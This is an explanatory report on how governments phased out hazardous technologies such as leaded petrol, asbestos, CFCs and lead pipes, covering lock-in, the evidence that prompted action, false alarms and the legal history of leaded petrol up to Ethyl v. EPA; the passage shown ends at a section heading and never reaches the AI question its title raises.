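# Phasing out hazardous technologies in wide use, and whether embedded AI could be withdrawn in the same way

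## What is a phase-out, and why are some hazards hard to remove?

A phase-out is a planned end to the making, sale or use of a technology, usually in stages with set dates. Since the 1970s, governments and manufacturers have tried to phase out leaded petrol, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), asbestos, the insecticide DDT, polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), lead water pipes, the fluorinated chemicals called PFAS, mercury and coal power. All nine were useful and in wide use before anyone set out to remove them. A few have almost gone, but others are still in place decades after the first ban.

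Two uses of lead show how widely hazards vary in how hard they are to remove. The easier one to remove was tetraethyl lead, a compound that refineries added to petrol to stop it igniting too early in the engine. Once a refinery stops adding it, the leaded fuel is gone as soon as drivers burn what is left in their tanks, though the lead already released in exhaust stays in soil and dust. Algeria was the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, and its service stations stopped in July 2021, according to the United Nations Environment Programme's announcement *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021).

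An old lead water pipe goes on carrying drinking water until someone digs it up, even after a ban on new ones. The United States has prohibited the installation of new lead pipes since June 1986, as the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explains in *Use of Lead Free Pipes, Fittings, Fixtures, Solder, and Flux*. EPA's *2025 Update to the 7th Drinking Water Infrastructure Needs Survey and Assessment* (2025) put the number of lead service lines, the pipes between the water main and a building, at 4 million.

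Even that count is uncertain. Water systems had reported 3 million lines, a figure that includes galvanised steel pipes with lead stuck to them. EPA estimated the other million by applying the share of lead among each state's known pipes to its pipes of unknown material. Where a state had sent no data for a water system, the agency assumed the system had no lead. EPA's previous estimate was 9 million, and it attributes the drop to better inventories. In *The EPA Now Says There Aren't 9 Million Lead Pipes*, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, questions whether the new number is reliable.

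### Terms and substances

Political scientists use "phase-out" to mean a gradual process. In a chapter of Koretsky, Stegmaier and colleagues' *Technologies in Decline* (2023), Adrian Rinscheid, Gregory Trencher and Daniel Rosenbloom define it as a deliberate policy to end a technology, substance or practice step by step. They contrast it with an abrupt ban, which gives firms and users no time to adapt. *The discontinuation of socio-technical systems as a governance problem* (Stegmaier, Kuhlmann and Visser, 2014) describes how the European Union phased out the old incandescent light bulb. A 2009 regulation took the 100-watt bulb off the market first and then lowered the permitted wattage in steps until September 2012. Governments can also use taxes, performance standards or the removal of subsidies. A producer may also decide to stop, with or without a legal order, which is called a manufacturer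 exit.

A phase-down is a planned reduction with no commitment to reach zero. The standard example is the phase-down of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), the refrigerants that replaced many ozone-destroying chemicals. Under the Kigali Amendment of 2016, countries must cut HFCs to between 15 and 20 per cent of a baseline by the mid-2040s, according to *HFC phase-down according to the Kigali Amendment*, a guide from the compressor manufacturer BITZER. By 2026, UNEP had counted ratifications from 173 of the 198 parties to the underlying treaty.

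A substitute is another product or practice that does the same job. A drop-in substitute needs little change to existing equipment, as with an LED lamp that screws into the old socket. Regrettable substitution means replacing a hazard with something that also proves harmful. HFCs are an example because they spare the ozone layer but warm the climate. UNEP's *The Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* gives them warming potentials from about 121 to 14,800 times that of carbon dioxide. UNEP projects that annual HFC emissions would have almost tripled between 2020 and 2050 without the amendment.

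An exemption allows a use to continue despite a ban, often for a limited time. EU law calls it a derogation. Exemptions can be specific. The American lead rules do not cover toilets, bidets or tub fillers, and Congress added fire hydrants to the list in 2013. The statute, as reproduced in Justia's *2015 US Code* (2015), also allows leaded joints needed to repair cast-iron pipe.

The installed stock is whatever remains in place after new sales end and is still in use or able to cause exposure. It is close to nothing for petrol, but most of the problem for pipes, asbestos roofing and electrical transformers.

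| Technology | Job and place of use | Main harm |
|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | Prevented early ignition in engines; in almost all petrol by the 1970s | Heart disease and stroke; damage to children's developing brains |
| CFCs | Refrigerants, foam-blowing agents and aerosol propellants | Loss of the ozone layer that filters ultraviolet light |
| Asbestos | Heat-resistant fibre in insulation, roofing, water pipes and brake linings | Mesothelioma (a cancer of the lining of the lungs and other organs); lung and other cancers |
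| DDT | Insecticide on farms and against malaria mosquitoes | Build-up in food chains; thin eggshells in birds of prey; probable cancer risk |
| PCBs | Insulating and cooling fluids in heavy electrical equipment | Build-up in fish; cancer; immune, reproductive and nervous-system damage |
| Lead water pipes | Carry water from the main into buildings | Lead in tap water, with no safe level of exposure |
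| PFAS | Thousands of chemicals for non-stick and stain-proof coatings and firefighting foam | Extreme persistence in water and soil; links between some of them and cancer and immune effects |
| Mercury | Thermometers, lamps, dental fillings, chemical plants and small-scale gold mining | Damage to the brain and nervous system |
| Coal power | Electricity generation | Carbon dioxide; fine particles that cause heart and lung disease |

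The properties that make a material useful often make it hard to remove. Industry valued PCBs for their chemical stability and fire resistance, as EPA (1979) noted when it banned their manufacture, but that stability also means they now accumulate in fish. Builders liked asbestos because it was strong, conducted heat poorly and resisted chemicals, according to UNDRR, the UN's office for disaster risk reduction. An asbestos roof can last for generations.

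### Four sources of persistence

A technology becomes embedded when people build other equipment, skills, contracts and habits around it, so that removing it means changing them too. An electricity company's PCB-filled transformer, for example, was a working machine with years of service left, and the chemical was only one part of it. Bruno Turnheim, in the Koretsky and Stegmaier volume, lists the usual causes of this lock-in: money already spent on factories and infrastructure, economies of scale, industry standards, and users' routines. Daily routines can keep people using a technology even when they would like to give it up. In the same volume, Ela Callorda Fossati and colleagues, studying the low-emission zone in Brussels, report that concern for the environment has little effect on how much people drive, because where they live and when they work often leave them no other way to travel.

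Producers have money at stake and usually some political power. Turnheim describes four kinds of power that established firms hold. They can spend money and use their access to officials (instrumental power), shape what the public debate is about (discursive), improve the old product just enough to keep it competitive (material), or rely on political traditions that favour them, such as a preference for free markets (institutional). The light bulb industry used at least two of these. American manufacturers and trade associations lobbied against efficiency rules and fought them in court, and some producers introduced a halogen version of the incandescent bulb that was 40 per cent more efficient. Bento, Nuñez-Jimenez and Kittner, in *Decline processes in technological innovation systems* (2025), judge that the halogen bulb slowed the change without stopping it. In the leaded-petrol campaign,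 local oil dealers and lead producers resisted UNEP's efforts.

Removing a hazard can stall even when the benefits far exceed the costs, because the two often fall on different people. In October 2024, EPA issued a rule that gives water systems ten years to find and replace their lead pipes. In *Lead and Copper Rule Improvements*, the agency estimates the benefits at up to 13 times the costs. The benefits go largely to residents' health, and the harm of leaving the pipes in place falls disproportionately on lower-income communities and communities of colour. But utilities have to do the work, and their trade body, the American Water Works Association, challenged the ten-year deadline in court as infeasible, citing limits on money, logistics and workers, according to the Environmental Policy Innovation Center's *EPA Is Right To Defend the Lead and Copper Rule Improvements*. The hearing was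 scheduled for 30 September 2026, according to NRDC's *Groups Head to Court to Defend Lead Pipe Rule* (2026). When a coal mine closes, the climate benefit is spread over the whole world, while the job losses fall on one town. Rinscheid, Rosenbloom and colleagues warn in *From terminating to transforming* (2021) that such concentrated losses can deepen inequality and feed resistance to the whole policy.

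A hazardous product may also be hard to remove because nothing good enough can replace it. Governments that ended the use of DDT on crops under the Stockholm Convention in 2004 still allowed it against disease-carrying insects. A phase-out may not last if it happens before substitutes are ready. Rinscheid and colleagues cite Sweden, which decided to abandon nuclear power and later reversed the decision. They also argue that a narrow substitution can leave the larger problem unsolved. Britain, for example, stopped burning coal in its power stations but kept burning natural gas.

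Unusually few of these obstacles stood in the way of phasing out the incandescent bulb. Its replacements fitted the same socket, and buyers who paid more for them saved on their own electricity bills. Large manufacturers already had newer lamps to sell at higher margins, and Bento and colleagues note that the European lamp makers' federation considered proposing a phase-out before any regulation existed. The phase-out took only three years from first step to last, but hardly any of the nine hazards in the table started from such an easy position.

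### Four dates, and what "banned" can mean

Four dates allow very different phase-outs to be compared: the first credible evidence of harm, the first binding control, the end of new use, and the end of exposure. Physicians were writing about poisoning from lead pipes in the nineteenth century. Binding federal control in the United States came in 1986 and more or less ended new use at the same time, although a "lead free" pipe could legally contain up to 8 per cent lead until Congress tightened the definition in 2011. The limit is now a weighted average of 0.25 per cent across the surfaces that touch water. Exposure has not yet ended. Water systems have until 1 November 2027 to complete a baseline inventory and begin replacing pipes, according to the National Association of Counties notice *U.S. EPA releases guidance for compliance with lead pipe removal requirements*. A ten-year replacement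 period starting then would end in 2037.

When someone calls a substance "banned", they may mean any of the last three dates. For example, EPA banned the manufacture of PCBs in 1979, but gave many industrial uses up to five more years and allowed PCBs to stay in existing enclosed electrical equipment under controls. It is therefore true that the United States banned PCBs in 1979, although companies could still use them lawfully afterwards. EPA acknowledges that old transformers and poorly kept waste sites can still release PCBs. The World Health Organization's *Asbestos* (2024) reports that more than 50 WHO member states have prohibited the use of asbestos. That figure counts countries that have reached the third date, whether or not they have removed the asbestos sheets and insulation already in their buildings.

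The dates depend on a judgement about what is "credible", and they differ between countries. Most rich countries had prohibited leaded petrol by the 1980s, but 117 countries were still using it in 2002. Illness can also continue after exposure ends, because of latency, the time between exposure and visible harm. For asbestos, latency is measured in decades. Britain completed its asbestos ban in 1999, but mesothelioma killed 2,146 people there in 2024, according to official figures in the UK Asbestos Training Association's *HSE Latest Annual Work-related Fatalities* (2026).

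### How researchers have studied decline

For a long time, scholars of technology wrote mostly about how new technologies emerge. *Technologies in Decline* calls this focus an "innovation bias" and traces it to the habit of treating technology as the means of progress. In their chapter of the book, Rinscheid, Trencher and Rosenbloom found 868 academic publications on environmental phase-outs between 1976 and 2021, with no more than ten a year in most years from 1990 to 2005. After 2016, output grew by 29 per cent a year, compared with roughly 5 per cent for scientific publishing as a whole.

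The gap matters because removing a technology involves more than reversing the steps that introduced it. Some people lose out, and the technology leaves problems behind. Stegmaier and colleagues point out that ending one set of rules generally means starting another, first to manage the phase-out and then to look after what nobody can dismantle, such as nuclear waste. Looking after what remains can take longer than the technology was in use.

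Researchers also distinguish passive decline from deliberate discontinuation. In passive decline, buyers and investors move away from a technology for their own reasons, as they did with the DVD. In deliberate discontinuation, someone sets out to end its use. Real cases tend to mix the two. The share of homes in the American Northeast heated with oil fell from 29 to 23 per cent between 2009 and 2015, partly because shale gas was cheap, and partly because neighbourhood groups campaigned against the pollution and authorities withdrew rebates for oil boilers.

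Bento and colleagues tried to put both kinds of decline into one framework. Earlier work had listed the "functions" that help a new technology grow, such as winning acceptance and attracting money. They turned four of these around:

- Delegitimation is the loss of social acceptance. Campaigners and industry associations made the ordinary bulb a symbol of wasted energy.
- Guidance toward exit means that firms and investors stop expecting a future in the technology and look elsewhere, often after a prominent company has left.
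- Market decline is falling demand, whether a rival product, redundancy or a ban brings it about.
- Resource demobilisation is the withdrawal of money, skilled people, suppliers and supporting services. American households found that loans for new oil boilers had dried up.

The team then reviewed 66 articles on light bulbs, heating oil, nuclear power and petrol and diesel cars, and found all four functions in every case. This is weaker support than it sounds, because they chose cases where decline was already visible. The set included no technology that lost its good reputation but survived, so it is hard to tell which functions a decline needs. One of the functions, market decline, is also nearly the same thing as the result. The four are useful as a checklist of what to look for, and the team expects others to revise them.

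The four functions fit some hazards better than others, though. Light bulbs burn out and have to be replaced, so a change in what shops sell soon reaches people's homes. A lead pipe stays in use without a manufacturer, an investor or a willing customer. All four functions could be completed in the lead-pipe industry, and the pipes already installed would still be under the street.

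## What kind of evidence made governments act?

Governments seldom restrict a product that millions of people use until someone has measured the harm. A harm signal is a measurement that shows exposure or damage and points to the technology as its source. Some of the signals behind these phase-outs showed that a chemical was present in blood or wildlife, but not whether it was doing harm. Others recorded damage, such as deaths, thin eggshells or ozone loss.

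### Lead and PCBs where they did not belong

In the early 1960s most specialists thought that some lead in the human body was natural. Their main authority was Robert Kehoe, a physician at the University of Cincinnati whose laboratory depended on money from the makers of leaded petrol. In *The Metabolism of Lead in Man in Health and Disease*, Kehoe (1960) called lead in human tissue inevitable, given the planet's natural environment. He had looked for people without industrial exposure, first among factory workers in Dayton, Ohio, who did not handle the petrol additive, and then in a village outside Mexico City. He found lead in both groups. But the villagers' tableware contained lead too, so neither group could show how much lead an uncontaminated body would contain.

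In 1965 Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, estimated the missing baseline, the amount of lead people would naturally carry, from the abundance of chemically related metals, such as calcium and barium, in the body and its surroundings. According to Caltech's *Lead*, a summary from October of that year, the average American carried about 100 times the natural amount. Average blood contained 0.25 parts per million of lead, which was regarded as normal, yet doctors recognised poisoning at only two to three times that level, 0.5 to 0.8 parts per million.

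Patterson and his colleagues also had evidence of where the lead came from. Lead has several isotopes, atoms of slightly different mass, and their proportions vary from one ore to another. The proportions matched in Los Angeles air, San Diego petrol and snow from a remote slope of Mount Lassen, but differed in prehistoric sediment off California. None of this proved that anyone was ill, and the baseline was inferred. Direct measurements of it, from old bones and teeth for example, came later.

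The Swedish chemist Sören Jensen discovered PCBs in nature by accident. He was looking for DDT in wildlife when his gas chromatograph, an instrument that separates the chemicals in a sample, kept registering substances he could not identify. In 1966 he reported that they were PCBs, which he had found in fish, sea eagles and other animals. He also found them in eagle feathers from the 1940s, too early for DDT to be the explanation. PCBs have no natural source, so any amount in an eagle had come from industry, and Jensen did not have to argue about a baseline as Patterson did.

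### Measuring the damage

Herbert Needleman and his colleagues measured lead in children's milk teeth because dentine, the hard tissue under the enamel, stores lead for years, whereas blood shows mainly recent exposure. *Deficits in psychologic and classroom performance of children with elevated dentine lead* (1979) compared 58 children with high dentine lead and 100 with low. The cut-offs were at least 27 parts per million and less than 5.1, according to the public health blog The Pump Handle. The high-lead children scored lower on an intelligence test and on measures of language processing and attention, and none of 39 other variables accounted for the differences. Teachers also rated the behaviour of all 2,146 children whose teeth the team had analysed, and they reported problems more often as lead levels rose. No doctor had diagnosed these children with lead poisoning. A study of this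 kind cannot rule out every other difference between families, but such differences are less likely to explain a steady rise with dose than a gap between two groups.

The most influential evidence against DDT was the damage it did to birds. Derek Ratcliffe, a British ornithologist, had noticed peregrine falcons breaking their own eggs. He weighed shells from collections going back decades, and in 1967 reported that they had suddenly become lighter in the late 1940s, soon after DDT came into use, by about a fifth in peregrines. Joseph Hickey and Daniel Anderson found the same pattern in American birds of prey a year later. Farmers had taken up other new pesticides in those years too, so the timing suggested that DDT was the cause but did not prove it. Feeding trials then showed that ducks given DDE, the compound DDT breaks down into, laid thinner-shelled eggs. A later report linked DDT to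 breast cancer, but Blair, Saracci and colleagues (2009), in *Epidemiology, Public Health, and the Rhetoric of False Positives*, note that further studies soon made a causal link look unlikely.

The asbestos evidence came from trade union records. Irving Selikoff, a physician in New York, traced the 632 men who were on the rolls of two insulation workers' union locals at the start of 1943. Fewer than a tenth of such workers stayed with one company for life, so no employer could have tracked them through its own files. *Asbestos exposure and neoplasia* (1964), which Selikoff wrote with colleagues, reported that 45 of the men had died of cancer of the lung or its lining by the end of 1962, when only 6.6 such deaths were expected. Smoking might account for some of the lung cancers, but hardly for four mesotheliomas, a tumour that was then extremely rare.

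The follow-up showed how long such evidence takes to appear. *Mortality Experience of Insulation Workers in the United States and Canada, 1943-1976* (Selikoff, Hammond and Seidman, 1979) also traced 833 men who entered the trade between 1943 and 1962. During their first 20 years of work, 23 of them died, compared with about 40 expected from population rates. None died of mesothelioma or asbestosis, the scarring of the lungs that asbestos causes. People fit enough for heavy work tend to be healthier than average, which hides early harm. Between 20 and 34 years after starting, 15 died of cancer, compared with 5 expected. In the older group, 93 men had died of lung cancer by 1976, seven times the expected number, and 38 had died of mesothelioma. A larger study enrolled all 17,800 members of the union in the United States and Canada in 1967. *Asbestos Disease Among Insulation Workers* (Selikoff,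 1980) reported 175 mesothelioma deaths among them.

The ozone case began with a prediction. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs, which hardly react with anything near the ground, drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks chlorine atoms off them. Each atom then destroys ozone in a cycle:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Chlorine from CFCs is not used up when it destroys ozone, so a small amount can destroy a great deal. Some governments restricted CFCs in spray cans because of this argument, before anyone had observed the loss.

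Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin reported a large loss of ozone over Antarctica in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* (1985). The British Antarctic Survey had measured ozone at its Halley Bay station since 1957, and Jonathan Shanklin checked the readings as a routine part of his job, he recalls in UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*. Early spring values in Antarctica were around 300 Dobson units, a measure of the total ozone overhead, according to NOAA, the US atmospheric agency. October values at Halley Bay were 30 per cent lower in 1980 to 1984 than in earlier decades, Susan Solomon and colleagues calculated in *On the depletion of Antarctic ozone* (1986). Models based on the atmosphere at 30 degrees north had predicted only small changes for at least another ten years. Molina and Rowland had correctly identified CFCs as the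 cause, but no one had foreseen how strongly extreme cold would speed up the damage. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that controls CFCs, in 1987.

### Five properties of a harm signal

The table compares the signals on five features that affect how quickly they can settle an argument: whether they show exposure or damage, how long they take to appear, how clearly they identify one cause, who can measure them without the industry's help, and whether they fall when use falls.

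| Signal | Exposure or damage | Delay | One identifiable cause? | Independent measurement | When use falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead in blood | Exposure | Weeks | Partly; isotopes can distinguish some sources | Public health surveys | Drops within months |
| PCBs in wildlife | Exposure | Years of build-up | Yes; no natural source | Any laboratory with the right instrument | Drops slowly, as old equipment and sediment still release them |
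| Thin eggshells | Damage | A few years | Yes, after feeding trials | Old egg collections | Shells recover over years or decades |
| Insulation workers' deaths | Damage | 20 years or more | Nearly, for mesothelioma; smoking complicates lung cancer | Union records | Deaths decline decades later |
| Antarctic ozone loss | Damage | Decades | Yes, after aircraft measured the chlorine in 1987 | Public research stations and satellites | Ozone recovers over decades |

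Independent measurement can also be useful after a ban, as when atmospheric monitoring exposed illegal production of CFC-11. In the argument over leaded petrol, the evidence that did most to settle the matter was a comparison showing that lead in people's blood fell as lead in petrol fell. The second National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES II) covered 27,801 Americans between 1976 and 1980, and government scientists measured blood lead in 9,933 of them, according to LEAD Action News, an Australian campaign newsletter. Petrol lead was already falling in those years, partly because new cars had catalytic converters that lead would ruin. Joseph Annest and colleagues published the comparison in 1983. Petrol lead fell by 50 per cent and average blood lead by 37 per cent, according to a summary by the Cry Wolf Project, an advocacy site.

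Blood lead had fallen by more than a third in four years, which was hard to reconcile with Kehoe's view that lead was a natural constituent of the body. Blind control samples showed no drift in laboratory technique that could have produced a false trend. LEAD Action News reports that the link between blood lead and lead in gasoline held in almost every group when the researchers divided the sample by age, sex, race, income, region and season. This made it less likely that the trend came from surveying different kinds of people in different years. *Relation of pediatric blood lead levels to lead in gasoline* (Billick, Curran and Shier, 1980) had already found a close association between the two in New York City children from 1970 to 1976.

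The survey was weaker evidence of how much of the lead came from petrol. If nothing else had changed, a 37 per cent fall in blood lead after a 50 per cent cut in petrol lead would mean that petrol supplied about three quarters of the lead in American blood (0.37 ÷ 0.50 = 0.74). But other sources, such as the lead solder in food cans, were probably also declining. An isotope experiment in Turin gave a lower figure. Refineries there had used lead from the Broken Hill mine in Australia, and when they stopped, its isotopic signature in residents' blood fell by 30 per cent. The share remains uncertain because the two studies covered different populations and used different methods, but neither result fits the industry's claim that car exhaust was a minor source.

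When a signal falls along with use, a government can also see what a rule has achieved. Pirkle, Brody and colleagues (1994) followed the American series to 1991, when average blood lead had dropped 78 per cent, from 12.8 to 2.8 micrograms per decilitre. But such evidence appears only after somebody has begun to cut back, perhaps for another reason. Asbestos deaths continue for decades after a ban, as they have in Britain, so a fall in deaths comes far too late to guide a decision.

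### Why the evidence came decades before the action

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) dates the first clear and credible warning about asbestos to 1898. That was unusually early, but many other hazards were known long before governments controlled them. *Listing Occupational Carcinogens*, which compared successive expert reviews, found that half of the substances now classed as definite workplace carcinogens already had that status by 1964. The share is approximate because the paper had to translate the older review's prose into modern categories.

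Some of the delay arose because industry held much of the data. Kehoe's laboratory dominated research on lead in the human body for decades. In 1936 a group of American asbestos companies paid the Saranac Laboratory in New York State for animal experiments, under an agreement that the companies would own the results. By 1943 its director, Leroy Gardner, had seen lung tumours in most of a small group of mice that breathed asbestos. He wanted a better-controlled trial before drawing conclusions, but the account his successors published in 1951 left the tumours out, so outsiders could not check the finding. Much of what companies knew about PFAS became public only through lawsuits.

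The usual rule on evidence favoured products already on sale. In the 1925 dispute over leaded petrol, the industry's defenders held that sales should continue until critics proved harm. Such proof is slow to arrive when everyone has some exposure and illness takes decades to develop, and ordinary measurement errors delay it further. Blair and colleagues give an example in which a workplace hazard raises lung cancer risk by 50 per cent and affects a fifth of the workers. If researchers classify 80 per cent of the exposed and 80 per cent of the unexposed correctly, they will label 320 of every 1,000 workers as exposed, but only 160 of those will be. That group's average risk is 1.25 times normal. Another 40 exposed workers are in the comparison group and raise its risk to about 1.03 times normal. The hazard therefore appears to raise risk by roughly 20 per cent instead of 50, which is small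 enough to dismiss as chance or bias.

Regulators also had reasons to wait. The European Environment Agency points out that the costs of prevention are usually visible, immediate and easy to assign, while the costs of doing nothing are vaguer and come later. A regulator that acknowledges a hazard must then deal with it, often against an industry ready to go to court.

### How often were early warnings wrong?

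All these cases have a selection problem, because people remember the warnings that came true. For *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), a chapter published by the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that critics had described as overreactions, mostly from four books, and found that only four were false alarms. They checked each case against later scientific reviews, and counted it as a false alarm if it had led to government action and the later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67 per cent or more, that the feared risk was absent.

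| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The 28 real risks include ozone depletion, DDT, PCBs, asbestos in schools and mercury in fish, so critics had at some point dismissed concern about each as exaggerated.

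Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced, but four false alarms in 88 cases is a poor estimate of how often regulators err. The 88 include 32 cases with no verdict and 11 in which no government acted. If only the real risks and the false alarms count, the rate is four in 32, or one in eight. The cases with no verdict include cyclamate, a sweetener that the United States banned in 1969 and the European Union still permits. Reclassifying a few cases like that would change the rate considerably. And the list came from polemical books, which cover famous controversies more than obscure rules that may have been needless.

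Hansen and Tickner's standard for a "real" risk has also drawn criticism. In *Regulatory False Positives*, a response to an earlier version of their review, Cox (2007) objected that it treated some disputed statistical associations as established causes, and regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values. He argued that even a nonexistent risk could count as real under those criteria. Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might classify the cases differently, and they published the full list so that others could try.

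The error rate was much higher in a different sample. Resources for the Future's *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of a book by Allan Mazur of Syracuse University, describes his study of 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971. An earlier researcher had compiled the list before many of the answers were known. Mazur judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken, an error rate of 42 per cent. Warnings from ordinary research at recognised scientific institutions were right more often than those from officials or campaigners, while the amount of press coverage made no difference. DDT did not fit this pattern neatly, because Rachel Carson, who made it a public issue with her book *Silent Spring*, was writing as a journalist.

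The two results are compatible because Mazur counted warnings, while Hansen and Tickner counted government actions. Many warnings turn out to be wrong, and regulators who demand strong evidence will screen out most of those. Hansen and Tickner offer this as one explanation for finding so few false alarms. The record therefore comes largely from cautious regulators, and provides little evidence of how many mistakes faster regulators would make.

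Acting on a false alarm can do harm. In 1976 the US government, expecting a swine flu epidemic, vaccinated 40 million people. The epidemic never came, and by mid-December officials had received 107 reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease linked to the vaccine, including six deaths. But none of the four false alarms involved removing an established product from general use. The saccharin rule required a warning label, the corn blight decision led farmers to plant more corn, and the food irradiation case was a delay in approving a technology. Hansen and Tickner argue that consumers lost little from that delay because better hygiene in food processing could achieve much the same result.

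## How was lead taken out of petrol?

In late 1922, before leaded petrol went on sale, the US Public Health Service asked General Motors (GM) whether the new fuel might be a serious menace to health. Thomas Midgley, who managed the laboratory that developed it, replied that the company had considered the matter seriously but had no experimental data. Sales began in February 1923 and did not end worldwide until July 2021.

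### Why lead beat alcohol

A petrol engine compresses fuel and air before a spark lights them. Higher compression gets more power from the same fuel, but part of the mixture may ignite too early. This early ignition, called knock, wastes fuel and can damage the engine. A fuel's octane rating measures how well it resists knock. In December 1921 Midgley's laboratory found that tetraethyl lead raised the rating sharply. The compound breaks down in the heat of the engine, and the lead it releases slows the reactions that cause knock.

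Two to four grams of the lead additive treated a US gallon (3.8 litres) of petrol and cost about a cent, according to *Ethyl*, a history of the additive (Kovarik, 2005). Ethanol (ordinary alcohol) also worked, but it had to make up 10 to 20 per cent of the fuel. A tenth of a gallon of ethanol weighs about 300 grams, so a refiner needed roughly a hundred times as much by weight. *Timeline*, a chronology of leaded petrol and its alternatives, records that Midgley himself patented an anti-knock blend of alcohol and petrol in 1920.

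The difference in cost was probably much smaller than the difference in quantity. In 1925 the Ford Motor Company told a government adviser that alcohol reportedly cost 10 to 20 cents a gallon to make. A gallon of a 10 per cent blend would therefore contain one or two cents' worth of alcohol, which would also replace some of the petrol. Ford competed with GM, so its figure may be optimistic, and *The Market-based Lead Phasedown* (Newell and Rogers, 2003) describes lead as the cheaper choice. But GM could also expect to earn more from lead, because it and its partners would sell the additive themselves, whereas any distiller could make alcohol from almost any crop. In 1923 Midgley estimated that the additive could take a fifth of the petrol market and earn three cents a gallon, or about $36 million a year. GM and Standard Oil of New Jersey formed the Ethyl Corporation in 1924 to sell it.

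### The refinery deaths and the Kehoe rule

The first people to die were the workers who made the additive. At Standard Oil's Bayway refinery in New Jersey, they had to open the reaction vessels between batches and breathed concentrated lead vapour. In October 1924 several hallucinated and became violent, and five died within a week. UNEP counts 11 deaths at plants in three states. Historians' totals vary, and one of Kovarik's is at least 19.

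New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales of the fuel. The companies maintained that it was safe once diluted, and a US Bureau of Mines animal study released on 31 October supported them. GM's contract with the bureau gave the company control over the results and when they came out. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, the leading American expert on industrial poisons, objected that the bureau had ventilated the cages well and had not let lead dust build up the way it would in a street.

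In May 1925 the Surgeon General called a conference of more than 100 industry representatives and health experts. The industry mainly argued that lead had no substitute. Frank Howard of Standard Oil called the additive "a gift from heaven". A few months later he told GM privately that blends of petrol and benzene, which Standard was already selling around Baltimore and Washington, resisted knock at least as well. The *New York World* reported that the organisers had planned to hear from inventors of rival additives, but dropped the idea and closed the meeting after one day.

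The Surgeon General then appointed six medical experts. They reviewed a study of garage and filling-station workers in two Ohio cities, some of whom had damaged red blood cells but no obvious signs of lead poisoning. They estimated how much lead the public would breathe using an Ethyl laboratory test in which 70 per cent of the lead seemed to stay in the engine. In January 1926 the panel reported "no good grounds" for a ban, but warned that wider use and longer exposure might change that conclusion and urged that research continue. Independent measurements in the 1960s found far more lead in city air than the panel had estimated.

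Robert Kehoe, whose industry-funded laboratory dominated that research for the next 40 years, was also Ethyl's medical director. He believed that some lead in the body is natural, and that lead does no harm below a certain level in the blood, which he put at 80 micrograms per decilitre for adults. He also believed that the public was far below that level. Anyone who wanted to limit leaded petrol therefore had to prove that it was already hurting people. This became known as the Kehoe rule, or Kehoe paradigm.

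Requiring proof of harm can be reasonable when independent scientists are looking for it. But one small group did nearly all the research on leaded petrol, which a Public Health Service official called extremely unusual in medicine. At a Senate hearing in 1966, Kehoe testified that his research had found no public health problem, so there was no need to consider substitutes. The geochemist Clair Patterson, whose estimate of natural lead levels had contradicted Kehoe's, told the senators that health agencies should not investigate such questions jointly with industry. Patterson lost research funding because of his stand against the industry.

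### The converter and the 1973 rules

The Clean Air Act of 1970, a law against smog, first forced unleaded petrol on to the American market. It required new cars to emit 90 per cent less carbon monoxide, unburnt fuel and nitrogen oxides by the middle of the decade. GM proposed to meet the targets with a catalytic converter, a device in the exhaust whose platinum surfaces turn these pollutants into less harmful gases. Lead coats the platinum and stops it working, so cars with converters needed unleaded petrol.

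The act allowed EPA to restrict a fuel additive if its emissions would endanger public health or damage pollution-control equipment. In January 1973 the agency used the second ground to require larger filling stations to sell unleaded petrol by July 1974, in time for the 1975 cars. Those cars had narrow filler inlets that only an unleaded nozzle would fit.

The oil companies sued and lost on almost every point in *Amoco Oil Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1974). The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, noted that making petrol without lead was neither difficult nor very expensive. The companies' main practical problem was that decades of leaded fuel had left deposits in tanks, pipes and lorries, some of which they would have to clean or replace.

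The health rule took longer. EPA published it in November 1973, after the Natural Resources Defense Council won a court order giving the agency 30 days to decide. The rule required refiners to cut the average lead content of all their petrol in stages, from about 2.2 grams per gallon to 0.5. EPA had concluded that it could not identify exactly how much airborne lead was dangerous, because people also took in lead from food and old paint. It therefore judged petrol by how much lead it added to their total intake.

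### *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA*

Ethyl and other companies challenged the health rule, and at first a panel of three judges set it aside, with one dissenting. The panel's test was close to the Kehoe rule. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of the decision, *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975), EPA had to show from facts that car exhaust added a measurable amount of lead to the body, and that this amount caused a significant health hazard to a substantial part of the population.

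In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), the full D.C. Circuit reheard the case and upheld the rule by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that the words "will endanger" did not require actual injury, since a hurricane can endanger a town that then escapes unharmed. Elsewhere in the same act, Congress had asked for proof of an "adverse effect", which suggested that it had chosen the weaker word "endanger" on purpose. Congress had also dropped a House proposal that would have made EPA base its decision on specific findings.

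The companies argued that harm must at least be probable. The court rejected any fixed level of probability, because danger depends on both how likely a harm is and how severe it is. A small chance of a grave injury can justify action, as can a larger chance of a lesser one. The court also accepted EPA's reasoning that lead from petrol should be considered together with lead from other sources. If the agency had to prove that lead from petrol was harmful by itself, the presence of lead in food and paint would have prevented the regulation of petrol indefinitely.

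The decision still required EPA to show a "significant" risk, not just suspect one, and to give reasons that fitted the evidence. The court also noted that the agency had ordered a gradual reduction, not an immediate halt. Because the ruling interpreted a particular statute, a regulator cannot rely on it in the same way where a law requires proof of actual harm.

### Trading and banking lead

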